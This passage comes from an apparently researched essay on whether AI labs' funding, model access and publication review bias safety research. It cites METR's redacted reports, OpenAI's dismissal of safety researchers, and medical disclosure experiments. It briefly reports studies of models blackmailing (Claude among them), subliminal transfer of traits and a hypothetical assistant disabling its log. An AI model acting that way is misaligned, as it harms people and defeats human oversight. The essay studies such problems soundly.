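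Free products may bias results less than cash does. In *Nicotine receptor partial agonists for smoking cessation*, another Cochrane team reviewed trials of varenicline, a Pfizer drug that helps people stop smoking. Pfizer had given most of the trials money or free supplies of the drug, and the reviewers thought the free supplies were less likely to bias results than the funding. This is probably the closest medical parallel to free model use, but it is the reviewers' judgement, not a measured effect. It also depends on the supplier staying out of the research. A company is involved in the research if it must approve papers before publication, as Thinking Machines Lab must for most work under its grants.

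### What researchers have measured in computing

Studies of industry influence in computing mostly measure which researchers have links to companies, and some also measure which topics they study. The main studies don't compare the findings of researchers who have these links with the findings of those who don't.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received money from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and funding during graduate study, the share rose to 84%. Among professors who had published on AI ethics and whose history was known, it was 97%.

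These percentages leave out everyone whose funding was unknown. If none of those professors had received a grant or award from the companies, the share would be 29% rather than 52%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The 97% figure is based on 32 of 33 people, with another 16 unknown. A single internship many years ago was enough to count as a tie. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* therefore goes too far in saying that the large majority of academic computer scientists have had money or a job from these companies. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that the pattern at four elite universities may not hold elsewhere.

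Their study measures ties only. It doesn't show that professors with company money reached different results from those without it.

Hagendorff and Meding come a little closer to answering this question, because they compared the content of company and university papers as well as counting acknowledgements. They searched for words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "security", expecting that academics might use them more. The difference was only about 3 percentage points, which is some evidence against the idea that companies ignore the social effects of their technology. But a paper that exposes a privacy leak and one that advertises a privacy feature both contain the word "privacy", so the search measures topics, not findings. The study also groups papers by the authors' employers, so an external researcher with a company grant would normally count as academic.

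Gnewuch looked at funding instead of employment and found that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. The study also compares citations, but not results.

The most careful work on ties concerns social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who had recently received money from, worked for, or published with staff of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. At least one author had such a tie in 49% of the papers, but a tie was apparent from only 20% of the papers themselves. The top 10% of authors received 79% of all support, counting each year of support from one company as one unit.

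The team also estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among their authors, editors or reviewers. That figure is less reliable than the 49% because it relies on 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, and they may not resemble the anonymous majority. One reviewer's past collaboration is also a weak reason to doubt a paper. However, public records miss many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that only 14% of the editors' years of company funding appeared in the public data.

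Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This would suit the companies, because it directs attention to users' behaviour rather than product design, but it doesn't show whether money changed anyone's research interests. It is also evidence only about topics, and the researchers leave differences in findings to future work. They list modest industry links of their own, including a past Meta grant to a project one of them worked on, which shows how hard it is to find experts with none.

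In an earlier article, Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain how a company could influence findings without falsifying them. Researchers at X, then called Twitter, tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of misleading posts. They measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing was over. Suppose a post would normally get 1,000 shares, 900 of them before the note. If the note halves the remaining 100, it cuts later sharing by 50% but total sharing by only 5%. The 50% figure is a reasonable measure of whether people respond to notes, but the 5% figure is a much better measure of whether notes stop misinformation.

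Critics chose this example to illustrate a danger, so it can't show how often company research has the same problem. The article proposes mechanisms and collects cases but includes no new comparison of sponsored and independent results.

| Work | Sample | Ties | Topics | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abdalla and Abdalla | 267 professors | Yes | No | No |
| Hagendorff and Meding | 10,772 machine learning papers | Yes | Yes | No |
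| Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2025 | Selected cases | Discussed | Discussed | Examples only |
| *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, 2026 | 295 social media papers | Yes | Yes | No |

Nobody appears to have published a study that compares the findings of lab-funded AI safety papers with those of other AI safety papers. The closest work compares the topics studied by researchers with different employers. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss and colleagues compared 383 company papers on safety and reliability with 795 university ones, and found that by the end of the period only academics still addressed ethics and bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that evaluated models after release. Outsiders produced 211 of them, and developers evaluating only their own models produced 17. That study maps which harms evaluators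 cover but doesn't compare developers' findings with those of outsiders.

*Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* examined 100 papers from a 2022 conference on language processing. Researchers had released code or data for 94% of the purely academic papers, compared with 75% of those with an author from a company. Companies may have good commercial reasons to keep code private, but without it outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments to check the results.

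### Fellows' unflattering results

Some of the best evidence that funding doesn't simply produce favorable findings comes from Anthropic's own fellows. In 2025 a team that included fellows published work on what it called subliminal learning. The researchers gave one model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls, although nothing in the numbers referred to them. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way when both models shared a starting point. This finding is awkward for AI developers, who often train models on text written by other models and rely on filters to remove anything harmful.

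The fellows' blackmail study, known as agentic misalignment, was even more embarrassing for Anthropic because its own model, Claude, was among the models that blackmailed most often.

These papers refute the claim that Anthropic allows its fellows to publish only good news. They also make it less likely that the company routinely discourages unflattering work, since a lab that wanted to avoid embarrassment probably would not have given these projects mentors and computing power. But they provide little evidence of how often a lab discourages or holds back less convenient work. Suppose fellows at one lab discover 12 serious flaws and publish them all, while fellows at another discover 20 and publish 12. Outsiders would see 12 alarming papers from each lab, and to tell the labs apart they would need to know how many projects had begun and what became of them.

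Anthropic's publication figures don't show why some projects went unpublished. If over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship, up to about 70 of the first 200 have not. Most of their projects may be unfinished or may have failed for ordinary reasons, as many four-month projects do, but an outsider couldn't distinguish these from any that the company found inconvenient. Even a complete list of projects would leave out questions that no mentor proposed.

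A lab may also gain from alarming results in ways other than being able to fix the flaw, though this doesn't make the results false. A danger that affects every company's models doesn't put the sponsor at a disadvantage, and publishing the result can strengthen the lab's reputation for honesty. If the lab favours regulation, the result may help to persuade governments. A frightening demonstration can also advertise how capable a model is.

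Abdalla and Abdalla describe how Google questioned the work of the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability because Oracle had funded the group and stood to benefit from criticism of Google. Google's critics use the same reasoning to question research that Google funds.

The best test of a lab's tolerance would therefore be a finding that brings it no such benefit, such as evidence that its main safeguard works worse than a competitor's. Neither of the two fellows' papers reports such a finding, though the blackmail study comes closer because Claude did badly in a direct comparison.

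### How far the tobacco and drug comparisons hold

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry. Both began to fund more research as public opinion turned against them. In 1986 the tobacco companies' research council claimed to have spent more than $130 million on independent research and to have supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. The science was often good. In 1990 tobacco lawyers showed a Mississippi jury a list of the universities and medical schools that had received money. A sponsor can therefore use research to improve its image whatever the papers find. This part of the comparison also applies to AI labs. Google, for instance, has publicised how many papers it has released on responsible AI.

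The comparison with tobacco is much weaker for the kind of research the sponsors paid for. Lawyers usually decided which tobacco projects received money, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous or nicotine was addictive. Most of the council's funding went to work unrelated to tobacco's effects on health, and some went to research on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. Anthropic, by contrast, pays fellows to look for dangerous behaviour in its own models. A closer parallel would be a lab that funded research on how people misuse AI but none on faults in the models.

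Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academics, because they have no internal documents like those from the tobacco companies. They do report one disclosure, a 2020 Reuters story that Google had told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research. They also admit that they chose tobacco as a comparison partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which made academics more willing to think critically about their own funding. That reaction may be a good way to start a discussion, but it is not evidence. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that many people think technology has done more good than harm, and that few would say this of cigarettes.

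Drug research is a better comparison, because medicines, like AI models, can be both useful and dangerous. In both fields the maker knows the product best, and researchers must make many choices about what to test and how. But a drug trial usually tests whether one treatment works better than another, so reviewers can classify most results as good or bad for the sponsor, while an interpretability paper may be neither. Much AI safety work resembles basic science more than a clinical trial, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that researchers know less about how industry funding affects basic science.

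A sponsor also usually has less at stake in a fellow's paper than in a drug trial. Regulators rely largely on trials to decide whether to approve a drug, so one result can determine whether a company earns anything from it. A fellow's paper rarely has that much effect on what a lab earns from a model. The drug comparison fits better where a safety test determines whether a lab can release a product or claim that it is safe, as a paid evaluator's report might.

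Defenders of industry-funded science point out that companies pay for careful and useful work. Sponsored drug trials did well on most of Cochrane's quality measures. Hagendorff and Meding found that industry papers covered major machine learning topics about two years before academic papers did. They also cite research showing that corporate-funded inventions led to patents and licences more often than those funded by the US government. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* cites the philosopher Torsten Wilholt for the view that applied research is no less sound than theoretical research. Wilholt also argues that some bias is inevitable in any science. Unsponsored researchers may be biased because they want a promotion or have spent years warning about the danger they are now measuring.

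These are good reasons not to dismiss a paper just because a lab paid for it. But the main concern remains, because research can be useful, early and well conducted and still favour its sponsor, as the drug trials show. Every researcher has some bias, but different researchers' biases may partly cancel out, whereas a sponsor's preference points the same way in every study it funds.

### How to test for a findings effect in AI safety

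Researchers could test this directly by collecting lab-funded and independent papers on the same question about the same models, such as how often an assistant disobeys an instruction or whether a safeguard stops jailbreaks. Reviewers who didn't know who had funded each paper would then record whether its results favoured the sponsor. They would have to judge results about the sponsor's models, its rivals' models and its conduct separately, because a lab may welcome one kind of bad news and dislike another. They should also record whether the abstract matched the data, because sponsored drug studies did worse than others on this measure.

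The study would need about 210 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if half of the independent papers favoured the lab and the true risk ratio were 1.27. Anthropic's first 200 fellows can't have produced enough by themselves, especially as many of their papers have several authors and cover different subjects. A study that combined several labs' programmes might have enough papers, but only on questions that many people have studied.

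A more efficient design would use papers that test models from several companies. Researchers have done something similar with statins, which lower cholesterol. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* gathered 192 trials that compared one drug with another, of which 95 disclosed industry funding. An invented example shows how this could work for AI:

| Who paid for the papers | Failure rate of lab A's model | Failure rate of lab B's model | A's rate divided by B's |
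| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A | 12% | 24% | 0.5 |
| Neither lab | 18% | 20% | 0.9 |

Lab A's model appears half as likely to fail as its rival in papers that lab A funded, but only slightly less likely in independent ones. Comparing the ratios partly allows for differences in how harsh the tests are, because a harsher test should raise both models' failure rates. Lab A's researchers might still have chosen a test on which their model happens to do well, but the study should detect that kind of choice. They might also have known better how to set up their own model, which independent researchers could check by repeating the tests with the lab's settings.

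*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* includes 20 sources from developers that had tested both their own models and other companies' models. Researchers could compare those results with outsiders' results for the same models, although this would measure bias in the labs' own work rather than in work they sponsor.

Neither design can detect unpublished results. To track those, the labs would have to register each sponsored project when it begins and later record whether it led to a paper and, if not, why. Such a register could omit the details of security flaws and still show whether projects with unwelcome results went unpublished more often than others.

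## What happens when the sponsor also controls access and publication?

A lab can influence researchers it does not fund if they need access to its models, because it decides who gets that access and sometimes what they may publish. A register of sponsored projects would not cover these researchers.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the researcher gets | What she can study | What she still can't study |
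| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The service any customer can buy | How often a released model fails | Why it fails, or how it behaved before release |
| Free credits | The same service at no charge | The same questions, with larger samples | The same |
| Fewer usage restrictions | Safety filters off, or permission to attempt attacks | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | How training produced the behaviour |
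| Internal information | Some mix of unreleased models, training records, logs and staff interviews | Why a fault arose, and whether the lab follows its own rules | Anything the lab excludes |

The hypothetical fellow whose coding assistant switched off its log could discover the fault through the public interface. With credits, she could run 2,000 sessions instead of 200. With the filters off, she could see what the assistant does when it isn't blocked. But she would need training records to find out whether the lab had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Lab fellows mostly work with just the public interface and credits.

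A developer can loosen a model's restrictions for outside researchers without giving them any internal information. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, outside testers of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could turn its safety filters down or off, but had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send the model inputs and read its outputs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave more access to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem in writing.

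### Dependence without pay

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access. It depends on the labs for this access because no donor can supply it.

A company can withdraw access from everyone at once. Meta did this in August 2024, when it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outside researchers had used to follow posts on Facebook.

Evaluators may also compete for better terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of evaluator access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and Anthropic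 said it would consider giving it more access and stronger publication rights after its current review. SecureBio therefore stands to gain from pleasing Anthropic while it evaluates the company's work. A trial period is a reasonable way to test whether an evaluator is competent and can keep secrets, but the evaluator can't be sure that the company is judging only those things.

METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticize a company without losing access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Five months later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. However, METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would have attracted attention, which is a protection a smaller group might not have.

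### Researchers with no agreement

Most outside researchers have only an ordinary account, under terms written for customers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that these terms discourage legitimate safety research. To test whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help, which the terms usually forbid. The company may then suspend her account, and she may fear a lawsuit. Even if no company ever sues, a cautious university lawyer might advise her against the project.

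The proposal asked companies for two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows agreed rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Researchers need both, since a researcher who loses her account can't finish her experiment, even if nobody sues her. Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

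Labs have gone further on the legal protection than on the technical one. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have adopted the technical protection for researchers in general. An Anthropic employee can request an exemption for a researcher, but this is a poor substitute because the lab still decides who gets one.

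### The Meta election studies

The closest precedent for giving outsiders privileged access comes from social media. Meta worked with academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose its 15 other members, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

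According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, the academics worked with Meta on the research questions and designs, but Meta employees ran the analyses on raw user data. The teams registered their plans before seeing the results. Meta paid for the experiments but not for the academics' time. The lead academic authors had the final say over what the papers reported, and Meta agreed not to block any paper over its findings.

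The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments lasting about three months. One replaced the algorithm that ranks users' feeds with newest-first order, another removed posts that friends had reshared, and the third reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. All three experiments changed what people saw without detectably changing how polarised they were. The fourth paper mapped what US Facebook users saw and found that conservatives and liberals were largely reading different political news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the same project, reported an experiment that removed political advertisements from users' feeds for the six weeks before the election and again found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

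Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project throughout as an independent rapporteur. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission" from Meta, as he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. That order could give the public an early impression that Facebook does little harm, even if every paper is accurate. Wagner also warned that outsiders can't tell what they are missing about a company's systems, and that the company has no clear incentive to tell them.

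Meta rejected the idea that it had limited the academics. Its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says they had "full operational and intellectual independence" and did not answer to the company. Both accounts can be largely right. The academics had real freedom within the project, but Meta decided whether it would happen and controlled the data.

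Researchers who control the text of a paper still don't control how a sponsor presents it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to research showing little evidence that key features of the company's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that the academics objected to this interpretation. Changing someone's feed for three months can't reveal what years of using Facebook had already done to them, or to politics generally.

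A more serious dispute began in September 2024 over the newest-first experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in which people saw more material from untrustworthy sources once the algorithm was off. NYU calls it surprising that Facebook's algorithm was not found to be a major driver of misinformation, given almost a decade of evidence pointing the other way. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) replied in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to the algorithm around the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. The experiment ran from late September to late December, so the changes were in force for much of it.

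Suppose, for example, that 10 of every 100 posts are misleading under the normal algorithm, 8 under newest-first order and 6 under the emergency algorithm. Researchers comparing the platform's algorithm with newest-first order would find more misleading posts under the algorithm if they ran the study in normal weeks (10 against 8), but fewer if they ran it during the emergency (6 against 8).

Guess and colleagues accepted that their results might have differed under another version of the algorithm, but they stood by their findings. Their defence is fair, because they measured what happened during those months and nobody has shown that they measured it wrongly. Meta had also spoken publicly about some of the emergency steps in 2020. But the study doesn't show what Facebook's algorithm usually does, which is what most readers wanted to know.

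This could happen without Meta interfering in the research, because Meta ran the platform that the academics were studying and had good reasons to change it. AI labs are in the same position because they constantly update their models and safeguards. An outside evaluator therefore needs the lab to either keep a version fixed during the test or provide a full record of the changes.

### What labs can remove from METR's reports

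In METR's agreements, pre-publication review has mostly meant that the lab can redact particular information but can't stop the report from being published.

METR set out its approach to risk assessment in October 2026. It wants developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Its reports already include statements about both.

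| METR report | What the lab could do | What METR disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed and approved the text | No redaction affected the conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, early 2026 | Four labs could redact | No redaction mattered to the conclusions, except where noted |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | The report describes every redaction that mattered |
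| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

According to Sato, a METR employee, the GPT-5 report omits details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. The last report in the table shows how much more a lab may remove when an evaluator sees more.

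METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

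Anthropic doesn't seem to have used these rights to hide disagreement. It let METR say in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's July models might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR did agree that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a reader who can't see it can't judge whether METR chose the right one. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, but it lets a company use the same redaction to protect both its lead and its safety case,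 and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

Anthropic's newer agreement with METR seems to limit the company's control more strictly. Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can challenge them publicly without revealing what they cover. The assessment of research speed was separate from that agreement and began before it, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

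OpenAI's November agreements place different limits on Apollo Research, Transluce and METR. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that, according to Apollo, OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo can say that it declined. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but it may set its own priorities only within a single training run.

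### OpenAI's dismissals

Internal access also depends on employees willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once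 needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it.

OpenAI said that all three fired employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, a research leader also wrote in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

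Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. It suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked to see the researchers' phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to him. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this, but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and all three researchers deny sharing any such information outside the company.

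The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published what it found, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company can legitimately dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, even if they also criticise it. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. Employees who don't know which conversations led to their colleagues' dismissal are safest saying less to evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors, which would protect both employees and company secrets.

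The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI instead signed agreements with four organisations in November, including METR. All three researchers still regard those agreements as a retreat from chief executive Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

### Which limits are justified?

Labs usually give three reasons for restricting outsiders: security, privacy and trade secrets. Each supports some restrictions but not others.

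| Reason | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Removing instructions for an attack, or a fixed delay while the lab repairs a flaw | Concealing the flaw for good |
| Privacy | Keeping raw personal data on the company's systems | Letting the company choose which analyses to run |
| Trade secrets | Redacting specific designs or figures | Changing a conclusion, or hiding that a redaction took place |

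A delay in publication needs a time limit. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker 90 days before they publish, so the three months the lab wanted in the fellow's case would be normal. A rule like Thinking Machines Lab's, which requires approval but sets no time limit, restricts publication more than security requires.

Evaluators can themselves reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes using codenames for unreleased models, even in private conversations, and keeping a separate secret copy of its code for each evaluation. Such precautions weaken the case for withholding information from evaluators, but readers still see only what the evaluator is allowed to publish.

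Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes that, because the company can't publish everything, evaluators examine the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. Financial auditors do much the same, but they apply accounting rules that many people have tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Redactions therefore do more harm in AI safety than in accounting, because other researchers need the evidence to work out what a good test would be.

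Trade secrets are the hardest case, because the feature a company keeps secret may be what makes its model dangerous. Anthropic doesn't share its model architecture, the basic design of its models, even with METR, and says such information carries a high risk of leaking. Yet the researchers OpenAI dismissed had been warning about new architectures that would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Without information about the architecture, an evaluator could still measure how much of a model's reasoning is readable, but it would struggle to tell whether the next model's reasoning is likely to be less readable.

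## Do readers trust sponsored research, and does disclosure help?

Readers can rarely check a study themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the researchers. Disclosing who funded the work should help them do so. Most evidence on whether it does comes from medicine.

### How doctors judge company-funded trials

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American internists (specialists in adult medicine) summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, one each for high blood fats, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, through features such as blinding, sample size and length of follow-up, and whether the funding statement named the NIH, a large drug company or no funder. Each physician read three summaries, which together covered all three levels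 of rigour and all three funding statements.

The physicians recognised the rigorous trials and trusted them more. But they trusted a trial less if a company had paid for it, and Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that they marked down strong and weak trials by similar amounts. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) describes the physicians as half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. That figure compares odds, so the share willing to prescribe falls by less than half. If half of the physicians would have prescribed the drug after an NIH trial, about a third would have done so after a company trial.

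Kesselheim's team found this worrying and, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), thought a trial's credibility should depend more on its rigour than on its funding. However, readers can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or had a ghostwriter draft the paper. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that if these problems are more common in company-funded work, it is rational to trust even a rigorous-looking trial less, though nobody can say exactly how much less.

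The experiment may exaggerate how much doctors react in practice. The participants knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding, according to *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the blog of NEJM, which published the study. Each physician also saw three different funding statements in a row, which made the funding hard to overlook. The company-funded version also gave the lead author a financial tie, as NEJM Clinician notes, so the study can't separate distrust of the sponsor from distrust of the author.

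Experiments that drew less attention to funding found little effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, recruited 354 French general practitioners and didn't tell them what the experiment was testing. Each read one summary of a real company-funded trial with a favourable conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors' confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the company, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' financial ties. Neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect only large effects, and their results are compatible with a fall of up to 1.3 points.

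In 2019, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* reported a similar experiment with Dutch psychiatrists. They gave summaries an average credibility score of 4.64 with a funding disclosure and 4.76 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. A favourable result had a larger effect, lowering the score by 0.81.

Doctors therefore seem to discount company-funded research when something draws their attention to the funding, but may barely react to a line about it at the end of a summary. National differences could also explain part of the contrast, since only Kesselheim's participants were American. Outside experiments, the discount appears to be real but modest. Leuz, Malani and colleagues found that other researchers cite medical articles with disclosed conflicts less often. According to Barrios and colleagues, the same team also found that disclosing a conflict made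 a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to enter a database of important studies for family doctors.

### How much trust a conflict costs

Barrios and colleagues asked economists and a representative sample of Americans how far they would trust various research findings, mostly in economics, and then told them about a conflict of interest. On average, the conflict reduced trust in economics papers by 30%. Even leading economists reduced their trust by 25%, so the effect isn't just a result of unfamiliarity with research. The details mattered a great deal:

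| What respondents learned | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received $1 million | −44% |
| The author was seeking a job with an organisation that benefits from the findings | −42% |
| The author took such a job two years after publication | −30% |
| A company supplied private data, and the findings suited it | −27% |
| The company kept the right to review the results | −52% |
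| The company gave up the right to review the paper | +12% |

A $1 million payment lowered trust by only seven percentage points more than a $10,000 payment did. Barrios and colleagues infer that people don't mainly imagine researchers selling their conclusions, since the larger payment should then look far worse. The small difference fits better with a belief that researchers drift toward a sponsor's view without noticing.

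If readers of AI safety papers react the same way, a lab could greatly increase trust in the work it sponsors by giving up pre-publication review, at no financial cost. A small grant of credits might damage trust nearly as much as a large fellowship. Readers would also put much less trust in the work of a fellow who hopes to join the lab, even if her stipend were modest. But no published experiment appears to test how readers judge lab-funded AI research, and they might react very differently to a paper that describes a flaw in the sponsor's own model.

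The 30% figure also understates how little people value a conflicted paper, because readers already suspect that many papers are conflicted. Barrios and colleagues found some form of conflict in 59% of papers in a leading economics journal, using a narrow definition. Suppose readers expect that rate. Let a paper known to be free of conflicts have a value of 1, and let v be the value of a paper known to have one. A paper that readers know nothing about is then worth 0.41 + 0.59v. If learning of a conflict lowers this by 30%, then

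v = 0.7 × (0.41 + 0.59v)

which gives v ≈ 0.49. This simplified version agrees with the team's estimate that a conflicted paper is worth less than half as much as a clean one. It also puts the value of an unlabelled paper at about 0.7, so independent researchers lose 30% of their credibility because readers can't tell their work from the rest. Reliable disclosure would give much of that back to them. The result depends on the assumption that readers expect conflicts as often as they occur. If they expected none, a conflicted paper would be worth 0.7.

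Expertise didn't consistently make respondents better judges. Economists who study competition between firms were more forgiving than finance specialists when an antitrust expert witness wrote a paper on antitrust, while finance specialists were more forgiving when a consultant wrote about a trading strategy. AI safety researchers may likewise be too lenient about lab funding in their own field. Barrios and colleagues got similar answers when they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni to simulate 1,000 respondents for each version of the questions, but this adds little evidence because a model trained on people's writing may reproduce their opinions.

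Americans seem to trust scientists but doubt their employers. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* reports 2023 survey data in which 84% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information. Yet 70% thought scientists would probably not publish a finding that went against the interests of the organisation running the study.

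### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Epoch required them to sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email the problems, because a model that has seen the answers in training will get a misleadingly high score.

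On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved 25.2% of the problems. The previous best was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions hadn't mentioned the company.

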